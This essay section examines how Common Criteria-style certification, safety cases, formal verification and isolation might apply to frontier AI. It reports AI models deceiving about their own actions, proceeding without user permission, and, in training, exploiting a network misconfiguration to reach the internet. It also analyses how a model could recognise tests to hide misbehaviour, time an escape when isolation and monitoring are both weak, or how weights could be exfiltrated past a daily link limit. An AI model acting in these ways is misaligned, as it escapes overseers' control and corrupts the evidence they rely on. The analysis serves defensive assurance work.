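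Their self-driving car shows what the approach could add to the Common Criteria. The car has a full specification for the conditions it was designed for and a shorter one for all other conditions. While the car is driving, monitors check whether the assumptions in the world model still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't. A Common Criteria certificate also rests on assumptions, but usually nothing in the product warns the customer when they stop being true.

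### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues raise the main objections themselves. One is that the world may be too complex for anybody to model accurately enough. They reply first that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and somebody has proved that the system is safe for n steps according to that model. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least

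(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate ε of 1 in 10,000 per step, this gives about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. A guarantee of 99.9% over 10,000 steps needs an error rate of about 1 in 10 million. These percentages are lower limits, since a wrong prediction does not always lead to harm. But someone has to estimate ε, presumably by comparing past predictions with what happened, and the estimate may not hold in new situations.

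They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require accurate predictions. That seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous system, where no auditor could read it. A less capable system could also do a lot of damage through a plan that went wrong.

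The third reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the best of the three replies. But the Common Criteria also lists its assumptions, and listing them doesn't make them true.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour both accurate and readable. They suggest listing things a person might do and proving that the system is safe whichever one happens. But if the list includes combining harmless chemistry answers into a weapon, the verifier would have to reject many ordinary answers, and if the list leaves that out, the proof doesn't cover the person the specification was meant to stop.

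One objection is that nobody can write the specification. Proponents reply that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for, and that AI systems could help draft and criticise specifications. The first point applies to methods for training a model, but less to isolation, which limits what a model can reach whether or not anybody has defined harm.

The last objection is that proofs need scarce specialist labour. One proposal is to have an AI system write them, trained only on mathematics and computer science and interacting only with a proof checker, so that it would learn little about the world and could do little in it. Making proofs easier to produce would do little to certify that a system "does no catastrophic harm", because there is no agreed statement of that property to prove.

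The main reason to try anyway is that testing alone has a poor record in unfamiliar fields. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. No theory yet lets developers calculate the behaviour of large neural networks in the same way.

### How far verification of neural networks reaches

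Verification tools for neural networks typically prove local properties, such as that no small change to the pixels of one image will change how a network classifies it. Such a proof can be useful for a camera system, but it covers only inputs near that image. A "small change" is also much harder to define for sentences than for pixels.

Dalrymple and colleagues described other options in 2024. Engineers could analyse a simplified stand-in for the network, or split a safety proof into smaller proofs for each part of the system. Splitting the proof is again limited by missing specifications, because some parts, such as an object detector, have none. Engineers could also replace a network with ordinary code that does the same job and verify the code.

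Work in 2026 still treats much of this as a goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that build a formally analysable world model as they learn and check their behaviour against it. Its evidence that this is feasible comes from reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards. Researchers have trained world models whose error can be measured and used them to improve an agent's behaviour with a safety guarantee. Neither result is close to a guarantee for a general-purpose chatbot.

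The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns that a world model can predict accurately and still be unsafe. Errors can enter through its observations, memory, planning or later updates, and then persist. A driving model could be right 99.9% of the time and make all its mistakes when a child runs into the road.

Researchers can guarantee that an output is correct when correctness has an exact definition, as it does for some translated code, but nobody appears able to guarantee the general behaviour of a frontier model. No model would qualify today for a top tier that required a guarantee of general behaviour.

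### Certifying the developer's safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases don't need a formal proof, and safety-critical industries have long used them.

The Common Criteria catalogue specifies the evidence each level requires. In a safety case, the developer also chooses the argument, and a reviewer must judge whether the conclusion follows. This suits a new technology, but two reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same case, the kind of inconsistency that led the CCRA to lower its recognition limit.

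Here is a simplified, invented case for a training run. The developer claims that the run will cause no serious harm outside its own systems, and gives three supporting claims:

- The model is unlikely to try to break out.
- If it tries, the isolation will probably stop it.
- If the isolation fails, monitoring will probably alert staff in time.

Suppose the evidence shows that isolation fails in 1 attempt out of 100, and that monitoring misses 1 escape out of 100. If the failures are independent, 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds unnoticed. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same calculation for redundant parts, also assuming independence. That assumption is doubtful here because a capable model could look for a moment when both defences are weak, or one wrong setting could disable both. A reviewer should spend much of the time checking whether the failures are independent, because separate certificates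 for the two defences would not show this.

OpenAI has moved toward safety cases for its own training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of AI capability.

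The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports the recommended measures. Developers should:

- clean the training data, so that training does not reward a model for cheating
- test the isolation by having partly trained models attack it
- store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter
- run live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

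Those reviewers all belong to the developer or its parent foundation, so this is closer to a vendor's own testing than to a laboratory's. Internal review can still stop a release. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Mowshowitz doubts that the safety-case plan is sufficient, but thinks fully implementing it would put OpenAI far ahead of present practice.

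The outside assessors who joined OpenAI in November add some independence. According to Mowshowitz, their first assessments are meant to complement the company's safety cases. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, has a team of six there for four months. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
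- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain how any redactions affect them. It can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. Outsiders learn more under this arrangement than they do from a Common Criteria laboratory.

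An auditor could also certify the developer's general process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sets out how the company assesses and reduces severe risks, to meet Californian and EU rules. It draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An auditor can check such a process in a reasonable time, but a company can follow its process and still misjudge a model.

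To make developers' cases comparable, somebody would have to write the equivalent of a Protection Profile. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's hope that standards could provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

A later OpenAI proposal is more specific. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model. This resembles a purchasing rule that specifies an assurance level, but the proposal does not specify how the requirement would be enforced.

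OpenAI's proposed measure of capability is also weak. It would rely partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

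### When the model recognises the test

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests, and testers assume that the product behaves in the laboratory as it will in use. Even when it does, the amount of testing limits what the results can show. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That inference is weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of finishing the test without a failure. For 95% confidence, the car would have to cover about three million miles without a failure.

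Tests can also miss failures that thousands of determined users find quickly. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

An AI model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for any test programme to rule out that a model is deliberately deceiving its evaluators, because the model could look for signs that appear only in tests.

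Suppose a model misbehaves in one out of 1,000 tasks that it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those that it does. If it recognises none of the tests, evaluators who run 3,000 have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognises 99 out of 100, only about 30 of the 3,000 can reveal the misbehaviour, and the chance drops to 3%. The evaluators would need 300,000 tests to get back to 95%. If it recognises every test, no number of tests will catch it. A report of 3,000 clean tests would look the same in all of these cases.

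Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress when recognition is too high. The easiest evidence of recognition is a model writing in its reasoning that a task looks like a test, but developers who rely on this evidence would undercount recognition when a model recognises a test without writing it down. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

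A model's ability to recognise tests affects Apollo's four claims in different ways. The claim about tests and simulated attacks is weaker the better the model can recognise them. The claim about internal use avoids this problem because the work is real, but it covers only past behaviour that somebody noticed. The claim about detectable reasoning supports both, so it probably deserves the closest examination.

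Evaluators could also examine the model's internals, as Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, will do during training. This might reveal silent recognition, but evaluators would need a dependable way to tell what a model believes, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider difficult.

A higher tier could require more tests, better disguised tests and deeper access, all of which would help. But unlike a firewall, a frontier model may detect that it is being tested, and an auditor could not reliably quantify the remaining risk without knowing how often this had happened.

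### The parts around the model

The equipment around a model is much closer than the model itself to what EAL5 to EAL7 were written for. Products that reached high levels typically had few functions and a stable design, and several of the parts that protect a model could have both.

One component that a top tier could certify is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. A developer could encrypt its model weights and keep the key in the module. The module would allow decryption only when two authorised people had approved it and the receiving computer had shown that it was running approved software. That policy is short enough to write in formal logic and would apply unchanged to later models. European governments also recognise high-level certificates for this class of hardware.

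Another is a link that limits how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the link allows 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who used the entire daily allowance would need about 100 days to copy them, which gives the developer time to notice. The link needs a counter, a rule that it sends a packet only if the day's total stays within the limit, and a reset at midnight. A vendor could prove in a few lines that the link never sends more than 10 gigabytes in a calendar day.

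Even if a vendor proved that no more than 10 gigabytes could leave over a link each calendar day, a thief could send 10 gigabytes just before midnight and another 10 just after. The vendor would need a different rule to limit every 24-hour period. The vendor would also have to assume that the link is the only way for data to leave.

Dalrymple and colleagues list similar candidates for early use, drawing on a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro:

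- computers that provably admit nobody without the right credentials
- AI chips that provably work only in a certain place or until a certain date, or that somebody can slow down or switch off remotely
- DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens
- sensors that provably erase their keys if someone tampers with them.

These are proposals. Verified kernels such as seL4 and certified data diodes exist, but no frontier developer seems to have announced that a formally verified component guards its weights. OpenAI says it isolates models with sandboxes that restrict what they may do, virtual machines that separate them from the underlying computer, and network perimeters that cut the cluster off from the internet.

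A verified kernel could in principle isolate the virtual machines from one another. The software that runs thousands of AI chips together is large and changes often, so designers would have to leave it outside the trusted part, much as the seL4 team did with Linux.

Certifying small parts also leaves much of the system uncovered. The security module protects the key, but the chips need decrypted weights to run the model, and anybody who controls those computers could copy the weights. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have also broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose starting from simple verified components, such as sensors and memory, and building larger systems whose proofs rest on the proofs of their parts. This resembles how a card maker builds on a certified chip, and it would have the same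 weakness, since a flaw in a basic component would undermine the proofs that rest on it.

These certificates could establish narrow facts, for example that a thief cannot get the key out of the module, and a safety case could cite that as evidence for one of its claims. None of them would show that a model is safe to release, because a perfectly guarded model can still give a legitimate customer dangerous help.

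### Isolation that depends on its settings

Isolation also depends on how people set it up. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A certificate for the isolation software would have assumed that administrators followed the guidance, so it could have been accurate even while the model was on the internet.

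Such assumptions are riskier for an AI system than for most products, because the model inside the boundary may be looking for a mistake in them. A Security Target for a model's isolation would have to treat the model as an attacker with unlimited access, and score its skill and available time accordingly. Those scores would go out of date with each new model, even if the isolation software never changed.

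Patel suggests a partial remedy for ordinary products that would also fit here. A device could have a command that reports whether it is in its evaluated configuration. Cryptographic modules have had a similar indicator for years, and some vendors already supply tools that check a product's settings against the certified ones. For an AI developer, an independent machine could run that check before each training run and refuse to start the run if any setting had changed. It would catch only changes to the settings that somebody had thought to include.
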